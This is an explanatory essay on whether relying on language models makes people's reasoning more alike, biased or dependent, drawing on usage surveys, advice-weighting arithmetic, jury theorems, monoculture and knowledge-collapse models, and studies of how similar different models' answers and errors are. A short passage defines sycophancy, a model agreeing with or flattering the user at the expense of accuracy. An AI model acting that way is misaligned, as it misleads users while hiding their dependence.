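# Does relying on language models for decisions make people reason alike or bias them, and when is that influence legitimate?

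## What exactly is being claimed when people say AI makes us think alike?

A language model (often called an LLM, for large language model) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all run on such models. Given the text so far, the model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the reply is complete. Much older systems also aimed to predict the next word, but they did it by counting which words follow which in short stretches of text, as Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani explain in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025). A large model uses billions of adjustable numbers instead of counts and is trained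 on far more text. Developers then train it further on sample instructions and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it.

Sourati and colleagues also warn that wide use of these models may standardise how people write and reason. "AI makes us think alike" is a blunter version of this worry, and it is too imprecise to test. It can mean that people's answers are becoming more similar, that they are drifting towards a particular answer, or that people no longer work out answers for themselves. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

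### What people bring to a model

People use models for decisions in roughly four ways. They ask for a recommendation, check a judgment they have already made, get help drafting an argument, or hand over a whole task and look at the result. The main difference is how much of an answer the person has before seeing the model's reply, and someone who hands over a whole task may never form their own.

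Recommendations are the easiest to count. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic filtered a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users, which left 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%. Anthropic excluded questions that sought facts or general opinions, so 6% probably understates the share of conversations that involve decisions. Someone who asks about the side effects of two drugs, for example, may well be choosing between them. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*, which sorts conversations by their main output, puts guidance at 11%, behind explanations (17%) and documents (15%).

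People use models for drafting in many different ways. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 55 people a model to use however they liked while writing an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some asked it for ideas. Others had it expand their own text, finish an essay from the first paragraph, review a draft or write the whole thing, and twelve refused to let it generate their essay at all. Anthropic compared how people delegate the same kind of job in two of its products. In the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article, person and model went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, a tool for longer autonomous work, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

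OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. The number of people may be smaller, because someone who has two accounts, or who visits from two devices without logging in, can count twice. Radar Digital, in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), traces this caveat to a footnote in OpenAI's earlier research. No reliable public estimate of the overlap exists. The Chinese news portal 新浪网, in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), reported over 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex, the OpenAI products closest to taking over whole jobs from users. That is equal to about 3% of the ChatGPT total.

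Surveying people avoids the double counting, but the survey here covers only one country. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) questioned 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter do so daily. Some 44% use ChatGPT, about a quarter use Gemini, and one in ten or fewer use Claude, so most American chatbot users have at least one product in common. Six in ten adults also read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so many people get a model's answer without seeking one. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of all adults use chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support or advice, while 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work.

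OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages into "asking" (seeking information or clarification), "doing" (wanting an output or a finished task) and "expressing" (sharing views or feelings without wanting either). BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* (2025) gives the split as 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people were more than twice as likely to be "doing" at work as outside it, where asking was still the largest category. The newer data leave out company accounts and Codex, so they probably understate how much work people hand over.

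All of this measures people's contact with models rather than the models' influence on them. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own count, since transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

### Three claims

*Homogenisation* is a fall in the variety of outputs, reasons or decisions across a group of people, whether or not their average changes. The term applies only to groups, so a set of two hundred cover letters can be homogenised but a single letter can't, however bland it is.

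*Directional shift* is a movement of people's average conclusion towards a particular answer, whether or not the range of conclusions narrows. For example, people who discuss nuclear power with a model might come away slightly more in favour of it but disagree with one another exactly as much as before.

*Dependence* concerns the relationship between a person and a source. Reliance is letting a model's output change or replace one's own answer, which is often sensible. Over-reliance is following a model more than its accuracy justifies, given what the user could know about it. Epistemic dependence is holding a belief based on someone else's knowledge, without being able to check the grounds oneself. Most patients depend on their doctors in this way, and few people would call that a failing.

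Saying that AI "makes" us think alike implies a comparison to what the same people would have concluded without the model, or from the source they would otherwise have used. A claim of any of the three kinds needs this counterfactual baseline, because people shared newspapers, textbooks and search engines long before they shared chatbots.

### Five people and a piece of advice

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the claims are. Suppose a person has a numerical answer, hears some advice, and settles somewhere between the two:

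new answer = (1 − w) × own answer + w × advice

The weight w runs from 0, for someone who ignores the advice, to 1, for someone who fully adopts it. The rule comes from the judge-advisor system, a standard design in psychology in which a person answers, receives advice and answers again. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a version of this design with models as advisers. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with the adviser for up to five minutes each, and then updated their answers. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate w from them, and they call it the weight of advice.

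Suppose five people estimate a quantity at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. Their mean is 50 and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 21.2. All five then hear the same advice, 60, and each moves halfway toward it. Their estimates become 40, 47.5, 55, 62.5 and 70. The mean rises to 55 and the standard deviation halves to 10.6.

The two changes have different causes. When everyone hears the same advice and gives it the same weight, the advice cancels out of the gap between any two people, and the gap shrinks to (1 − w) times what it was. The content of the advice makes no difference to this. Advice of 6,000 would send the mean to 3,025 and leave the spread at the same 10.6. The mean moves by w × (advice − old mean), so it stays put if the advice happens to match the group's average. Once people hear different things, almost any combination is possible:

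| What the five people hear | Weight | New answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 50 | 21.2 |
| All hear 60 | ½ | 40, 47.5, 55, 62.5, 70 | 55 | 10.6 |
| All hear 50 | ½ | 35, 42.5, 50, 57.5, 65 | 50 | 10.6 |
| Each hears their own answer plus 10 | ½ | 25, 40, 55, 70, 85 | 55 | 21.2 |
| Each hears their own answer | any | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 50 | 21.2 |
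| They hear 35, 50, 65, 80 and 20 respectively | 1 | 35, 50, 65, 80, 20 | 50 | 21.2 |
| The lower two hear 0, the upper two hear 100, the middle one hears nothing | ½ | 10, 17.5, 50, 82.5, 90 | 50 | 32.6 |

Advice of 50 brings people's views closer together without changing the average. Advice that is ten points above each person's own view raises everyone's view by a similar amount, so a study that measured only variety would miss the effect.

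Advice that repeats the user's own answer is the extreme case of what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The user's answer stays the same whatever the value of w, so a person who would have adopted any figure looks exactly like a person who ignored the advice. Dependence is also hidden in the group where each person adopts a different figure at full weight. All five have given up their own answers, but neither the mean nor the spread shows it. People can therefore depend completely on the advice without their answers becoming more alike or shifting overall.

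Two models with opposed advice widen the spread by half, but only because the people with low estimates hear 0 and the people with high estimates hear 100. If the advice were swapped, the spread would fall to 12.7. A single shared adviser can also widen the spread. If the advice is 100, and the people at 65 and 80 give it half weight while the rest ignore it, the standard deviation rises to 26.9. So knowing that many people consult one model is not enough to tell whether they end up closer together.

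The rule has limits. It requires the person's own answer, which someone who hands over a whole task may not have. It also doesn't work for choices like one between two job offers, where nobody can settle halfway. A better measure of variety there is the chance that two people picked at random choose differently. Finally, w measures only reliance. Whether half weight is too much depends on how accurate the adviser is and what the person could know about that accuracy, and five estimates and a piece of advice don't show either.

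### Alike in wording, alike in thought

When people write sentences rather than numbers, it becomes harder to say whether their answers are alike, because they can be similar in surface or in substance. Surface is how something is expressed, such as its wording, format or variable names. Substance is what someone claims, chooses or attempts. A thousand letters typed by one secretary will look much alike but may contain a thousand different requests. Two programs can also contain the same mistake while sharing hardly a line of text.

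Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce an edit that shows how poorly the amount of rewording tracks the change in meaning. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A model instructed to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason for the conclusion, though it would have looked modest in a simple count of changed words.

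Sourati and colleagues would object to separating expression from thinking too sharply. In their view, variation in expression also reflects deeper cognitive and social differences, and a reader can often tell something about a writer's background from the prose. That is a fair reason to mind if everyone's prose becomes the same. But similar prose does not prove similar thinking, which has to be shown with evidence about people's claims and choices.

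### Good for each, worse for all

Individual users are poorly placed to notice homogenisation because they can't see whether many other people have received the same suggestion. Three in ten US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it, but these answers describe only the respondents' own experience.

The two perspectives can lead to opposite conclusions about the same five estimates. Suppose people give the original advice of 60 half weight, and the true answer is 40. Their average error falls from 20 to 15, and three of the five get closer to the truth. But if a committee averages the five answers, its estimate rises from 50 to 55, so its error grows from 10 to 15. Before the advice, two people were below the true figure and pulled the average down, but afterwards nobody was below it. Had the true answer been 60, the same advice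 would have halved both the average individual error and the committee's error.

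## Why would a shared adviser reduce variety, and when does that do harm?

The committee of five did worse after hearing the advice because its members' mistakes no longer cancelled out. Averaging reduces errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone makes.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity and are right on average, though not on each occasion. Let s² be the variance of one person's error, meaning the average of its square. Let ρ (rho) be the error correlation, the degree to which two people are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. It is 0 if one person's mistake gives no clue to anyone else's, and 1 if their mistakes always match. The error of the group's average then has the variance

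s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The formula comes from squaring the sum of everyone's errors. The result contains n squares of one person's error, which average s², and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, which average ρs². Averaging the answers divides the sum by n, and so its square by n².

The formula has two parts. The shared part of the error is ρs², and the private part is (1 − ρ)s². The group's average keeps all of the shared part but only one nth of the private part. Here are three groups of 100 people:

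| Group of 100 | s² | ρ | Shared part | Private part | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly independent judges | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.109 |
| Better judges with a common adviser | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.302 |
| Judges with a very accurate common adviser | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.090 |

In the second group, each person's error variance is half what it was in the first, but the group's error variance is nearly three times as large. The hundred people together do no better than two independent judges of the same skill would. In the third group, the adviser is so accurate that both the individuals and the group improve, even though people's errors are almost identical. When the correlation between people's errors is 0.9, individual error variance has to fall from 1 to about 0.12 before the group improves, so an adviser that removed 80% of it would still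 leave the group worse off.

This can happen even when each person uses the adviser sensibly. Under the earlier rule, a person moves a fraction w of the way towards the advice. If everyone's errors, including the adviser's, are independent with variance 1, the best w for each person is one half, which cuts their error variance to 0.5. But if all hundred people do this, the error variance of their average rises from 0.01 to about 0.25, because every answer now includes part of the adviser's error. The best w for the group is 1/101, which gives the adviser the same weight as each person.

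The formula applies only when somebody combines the answers, as committees, polls and markets do. A hundred patients who each choose their own treatment don't combine their answers, so for them the second group is better than the first. Correlation affects only whether their mistakes are spread out or all come at once. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If everyone's answers are too high by the same amount on every question, the average is too high by that amount, however large the group. Which of the three groups real people resemble is an empirical question, and later sections cover the evidence on forecasters.

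### Juries and their advisers

The French mathematician Condorcet published the equivalent result for yes-or-no questions much earlier, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls it the first and simplest of its kind. If voters err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a larger jury's majority is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the jury grows. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a jury of three is right 65% of the time, and the majority in a jury of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

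If the 101 voters share an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and each separately adopts its answer with probability one half, each voter is right 75% of the time instead of 60%. But the majority is right only about 90% of the time, down from 98%. When the adviser is wrong, only about 30% of the voters get the right answer, so the majority is wrong too, and adding more voters doesn't help. For a large jury to outvote a mistaken adviser, the share of voters who follow it must stay below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is a voter's accuracy without the adviser. When p is 60%, that limit is one voter in six.

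Juries were fallible before people consulted language models. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in tension, and that the infallibility of huge groups rests on premises nobody has justified. People become competent largely by reading the same evidence, so when that evidence is misleading, most of them will be wrong together. The newspapers and textbooks people would otherwise rely on also correlate their errors.

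People might try to regain independence by asking several models. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that a panel of truly independent advisers would often disagree. With 20 advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers are on each side on about 61% of questions. Such disagreement doesn't mean the panel has failed, but a narrow majority is less reliable. With 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 94% of cases overall but in only 85% of those where the vote splits eight to six.

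A unanimous vote is hard to interpret because it looks the same to the user whether the advisers are independent or copies of one another. Three independent advisers with 80% accuracy are all wrong on 0.8% of questions, while three copies of one such adviser are all wrong on 20%. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing the number of disagreements in a panel with the number expected from independent advisers, after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy. If there are fewer than expected, the advisers' errors are probably linked.

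### Firms that want the same candidates

Averaging and voting assume that people share a goal, but shared advice can also do harm among competitors. The standard reference on this is Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Monoculture means that many decision-makers depend on the same system, or on systems that fail together. The usual worry, borrowed from farming, is that one unexpected shock could make them all fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens.

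In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. A coin toss decides who hires first, and each firm takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Their theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, regardless of what its rival does, even though both firms would be better off if neither used it. This resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where every driver has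 reason to use a new road but everyone's journey takes longer as a result.

The following example uses their rules with invented numbers. Three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 59.5%. Both make errors according to the Mallows model, in which rankings with more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

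| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.636 | 0.617 |

Each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Once both have switched, each gets 0.617 instead of 0.621. The firm that hires second now takes the second name on the same list, when it could have had an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. It also faces a rival that is better at hiring the good candidates.

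In this example, the loss is under 1% and occurs only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between roughly 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own human, and above it both firms gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan report losses of about 4% in one case and, in a case with three firms, an average hire worth .551 instead of .552. The effect also depends on the kind of noise in the rankings. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. With another kind of noise and 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

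Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later put a limit on the damage. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, they proved that when each firm picks its own source of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible assignment of sources would achieve, for any number of firms and sources. They call the result reassuring, though it still allows a loss of up to half. It also requires each source to be more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If some sources are systematically biased, with no limit on how far they violate this condition, the possible loss has no limit either.

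With many firms the comparison changes again, and the result depends on whose interests count. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, compare a market where all firms share one noisy estimate of each applicant with a market where each firm makes its own. Under separate estimates, the firms collectively hire almost exactly the best applicants, provided that extreme errors are rare enough, because a good applicant needs only one firm to notice them, and with many firms one nearly always does. If a shared estimate is too low, every firm overlooks the applicant. Yet applicants on average do better under the shared estimate, because anyone rated highly gets offers from every firm and can take their first choice. The number of people without a job is the same in both markets, since the number of openings is fixed.

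Firms can also respond to the crowding. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, assume that every firm sees the same scores and has limited time for interviews. If all of them interview the top scorers, they waste most of their effort on the same few people. Firms that take one another into account spread out, and a firm might interview the top and third tenths of the applicants and skip the second. When there are few interview slots, this recovers nearly all of the loss. But a firm has to know how many others are after the same candidate, and it would need hundreds of past cases to work this out from its own records. Someone who asks a chatbot which jobs to apply for has even less information about the competition.

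### Knowledge that nobody adds to

Everything so far concerns a single round of decisions. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models many rounds, in which people's own efforts to learn also maintain common knowledge.

The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) models decisions that each need two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge, such as how stocks differ from treasury bonds, and knowledge of their own situation, such as how much risk they can bear. The model assumes that knowledge of one's own situation is useless without the general knowledge to interpret it.

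People choose how much effort to put into learning. Their effort teaches them about their own situation and adds slightly to the general knowledge that everyone will draw on later. Each person's contribution is too small for them to take into account, so they learn only for their own benefit. The AI advises each person about their situation. The more accurate its advice is, the less people gain by working things out themselves, so they put in less effort. They are better off for now, since they get good answers with less work.

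The stock of general knowledge, X, is a precision, the inverse of a variance, so a higher X means less uncertainty. It changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much each unit of their effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. New diseases and financial products make old knowledge obsolete, so the stock of knowledge shrinks unless people replenish it. A smaller stock makes effort less rewarding, because facts about one's own situation are less useful to someone who can't interpret them, so people learn even less.

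Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this with an elasticity, ε, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When the stock X is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power ε/2. If ε is above the critical value of 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than the effort needed as X falls, and a small stock dwindles to nothing.

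When ε is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a healthy stock of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. If accuracy is above the threshold, every community loses it all. When ε is below 4, this collapse doesn't happen at any finite accuracy, but better AI advice still leaves a smaller stock. Under a further technical condition, and where some AI advice helps at all, long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator might withhold AI advice until general knowledge recovers and then cap the advice's accuracy. Pooling human knowledge more effectively always helps in their model, though the accuracy threshold for collapse rises only with the logarithm of I.

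The harm here comes from dependence on the AI. Because it tailors its advice to each person, people's decisions can remain as varied as ever while their shared stock of knowledge disappears.

### Objections to the collapse model

The condition on ε is demanding, and nobody has measured this elasticity. If it were 4, a 10% fall in the reward for effort would cut effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it the pivotal unknown and expect it to vary a great deal. Licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine answers well, but someone fixing a spreadsheet may have no reason to learn beyond getting it to work. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical, have identical preferences and never overlap, and argues that adding the older generation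 would change the model's results on stability. Both objections seem right to me as criticisms of any claim about society as a whole, but a collapse could still happen in particular fields.

Kallel and El Louadi also question the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, which are general knowledge by any reasonable definition, and comparable systems in mathematics and weather forecasting. An assistant might also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that each hour of human effort adds more to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption in an extension, where AI supplies some general knowledge and the stock never reaches zero. But they hold that supply fixed while the AI's advice improves. This is probably the model's weakest point, because if the same advances improve both,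 the stock could grow even as people's effort falls.

Another criticism is that similar fears about earlier technologies proved largely unfounded. Socrates feared that writing would ruin memory, and Kallel and El Louadi list other examples, though they concede that earlier tools stored or transmitted reasoning and did not replace it. They also doubt that any developer would agree to make its product less accurate, but the mechanism could be real even if that remedy is hopeless.

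Kallel and El Louadi cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This could mean that programmers are reasoning less, or that they have moved the same reasoning into private chats. Comparing fields would be a better test. If the model is right, public contributions should drop where people learn only to get a task done, but not where professional rules keep them learning.

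### One assistant or many

If the trouble is that everyone hears the same thing, personalised assistants look like an obvious remedy. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this for writing style. Each author has a preferred style and repeatedly adapts to a model's. If every author gives the model's style a weight λ and their own preference the rest, their styles settle at

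(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

This is the same rule as for taking advice, so the differences between authors again shrink to (1 − λ) times the differences between their preferences. They disappear only if λ is 1 or the authors wanted the same style to begin with. Retraining the shared model on the authors' output changes the style they converge towards but not these differences. When each author has a model that learns from that author, distinct styles can last indefinitely.

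Thejaswi and colleagues also let authors choose how far to conform. Standard prose is clearer and may please reviewers, so each author has a reason to adopt it, but no author takes into account what others lose when distinctive writing disappears. Authors can therefore conform more than is good for them collectively. All of this concerns style, and it would take much more to show the same for reasoning. Assistants built on one underlying model could write in many different voices and still get the same fact wrong. An assistant that learns a user's opinions and repeats them would preserve variety without correcting anyone's mistakes.

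Specialised models may do more to preserve variety, because they draw on different information. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every environment the paper models, and that replacing them with a single global system worsens it on at least one dimension. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a related idea on actual language models, though very small ones. They divided a fixed body of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, then retrained the models for ten rounds on their pooled output and measured how well they predicted genuine text. The single model did best at first because it had seen the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average performance over all ten rounds. These models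 learned mostly from one another's output, so the result is more relevant to future training data than to people who consult a chatbot.

### When variety is worth nothing

Variety is useful in these models only when it adds independent information. Suppose each of the hundred judges added a random number to their estimate. Their answers would vary more and their errors would correlate less, but their shared error would be just as large, and the group's average would get slightly worse. So when variety falls, people may have picked up a shared error, or they may just have stopped making individual errors.

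When a question has a settled answer, the variety that a shared adviser removes is usually error. A hundred people who multiply 17 by 24 in their heads will give a range of answers, but with a calculator they will all get 408. The differences came from mistakes, so losing them does no harm. Some agreement is useful even where no answer is correct in itself. Shared spelling and terminology, for example, let readers follow one another's work. Many of the decisions people bring to a model combine questions that have a settled answer with questions that don't. Every reply should give the same known side effects for a drug, but whether to put up with them depends on the patient, and patients may have good reasons to choose differently.

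## How alike are the answers that different models give?

Asking several models for advice restores independence only if their answers differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most prominent evidence that the answers often don't differ. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

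### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended questions, meaning ones with many good answers, from real chatbot conversations. They had models answer a sample of 100 of these questions, 50 times each. In their main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver."

To measure similarity on a larger scale, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, a and b:

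similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different questions typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

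Jiang and colleagues also looked for similarity between models. For each question, they pooled all 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, they would all have come from one. The researchers concluded that using several models does not guarantee variety, and warned that repeated exposure to such similar text could narrow human thought. Their data cover only the models' answers. The next section covers whether people's own writing has become more alike.

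### Similar compared with what?

Both the division of the metaphors into two groups and the 0.8 threshold are now in doubt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models and used a language model to identify what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the answers Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the original models, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%. Automatic clustering of the new answers, on time and eleven other topics, found at least 4 groups and as many as 52, depending on the topic and method. Jiang and colleagues' October 2026 revision calls the weaver group secondary.

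The correction makes the models look more alike on this one prompt, since answers are more concentrated when one metaphor accounts for 80% or 90% of them than when two metaphors split them evenly. But answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics, so they're a poor guide to the rest.

The threshold is the bigger problem, because two answers to the same question share a topic, much of their vocabulary and usually a format, all of which raise their similarity score whether or not they express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of the original answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the ideas once with a language model and once by clustering.

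| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same question, any ideas | – | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used a sampling method meant to increase variety. A score of 0.8 is fairly ordinary for different answers to the same question, though it would be extraordinary for answers to unrelated questions. Still, the answers in the last row pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so part of the effect remains.

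The remaining surplus is hard to interpret because the stricter comparison leaves out every pair of answers that share an idea, and any group of people would produce some such pairs too. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the phrase "as busy as a", which most English speakers would finish the same way, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The surplus therefore shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they repeat them more than people would.

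The count of eight models has the same weakness, because nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 human writers. If the answers gave no clue to which model wrote them, the count would be about 22, as it would be for 50 answers drawn at random. Eight is closer to one than to 22 but, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, far from both.

Settling this would require people's answers to the same questions. Jiang and colleagues collected none. Schaeffer and colleagues asked online participants to answer three prompts, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

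### Models beside people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on simpler tasks, giving three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a fork or a book, another for a chain of associations from a starting word, and the third for ten words as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, they used seven of the models, each from a different developer, and measured the average distance between two respondents' answers (1 minus the similarity score, so higher means more varied).

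| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, slightly more so on two tests and slightly less on the other, so someone who judged a single list of uses for a fork would see nothing wrong with it. Part of the gap in variety between models and people may reflect the form of the answers, since it halved when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses. Five versions of Meta's Llama gave answers about as varied as those of models from unrelated companies, so changing provider made little difference.

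Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name one item in each of 96 categories, usually eight times per category, and counted exact matches instead of scoring similarity. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of those for tools. In 28 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the most common answer accounted for 58%. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

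Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 of these categories with an older survey of American undergraduates. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students' first answers. The procedures differed, because the students listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one. In the 14 categories with full data, counting only each model's most frequent answer, the models' answers were as varied as about 2.2 equally popular answers per category, compared with 8.9 for the students. Countries were an exception. Two thirds of the students named the United States, which the models almost never did, so a group of people from one place can be more uniform than a group of models.

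Judging what matters in an article is closer to making a decision than naming a tree is. The tree prompt also almost invites a typical example. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models with people who had highlighted 120 web documents for their own purposes on a reading platform. Each model ranked a document's sentences by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth, or 14 sentences in a typical document of 70. In such a document, two readers shared 4.1 of their 14 sentences, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7.

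Much of this overlap arises because readers and models both favour sentences in certain positions, such as the opening, and of certain lengths. After subtracting the overlap that these preferences would produce, two readers shared 0.6 sentences and the two models shared 2.8. That pair of models is unusually close. The median pair shared about 1.3, still more than twice the readers' figure, and the smallest models agreed with one another no more than readers did.

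Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who work for the company Glasp, report two ways their procedure also favoured the models. When readers had highlighted too many sentences, the researchers cut their selections at random, but they kept each model's top choices. When they cut GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 5's selections at random too, the gap halved. They also gave all the models the same instruction and the readers none, and no correction can fully remove that difference. Still, no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did, so the models were converging on something other than what people found worth marking.

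Search engines are another useful baseline, because many people would otherwise have used one. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics and collected about 70 million claims from the replies. Every model gave less varied information than a Google search. GPT-5 came closest, at least 18.7% below Google. These results measure the variety within each model's answers rather than the similarity between models. The loss of useful variety for users could be smaller than the figure suggests, because most people don't read everything a search returns, and web pages sometimes differ because one of them is wrong.

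### Wrong in the same direction

Similar errors matter more than similar wording to a person who consults several models to catch mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability, and Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) to get the error. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

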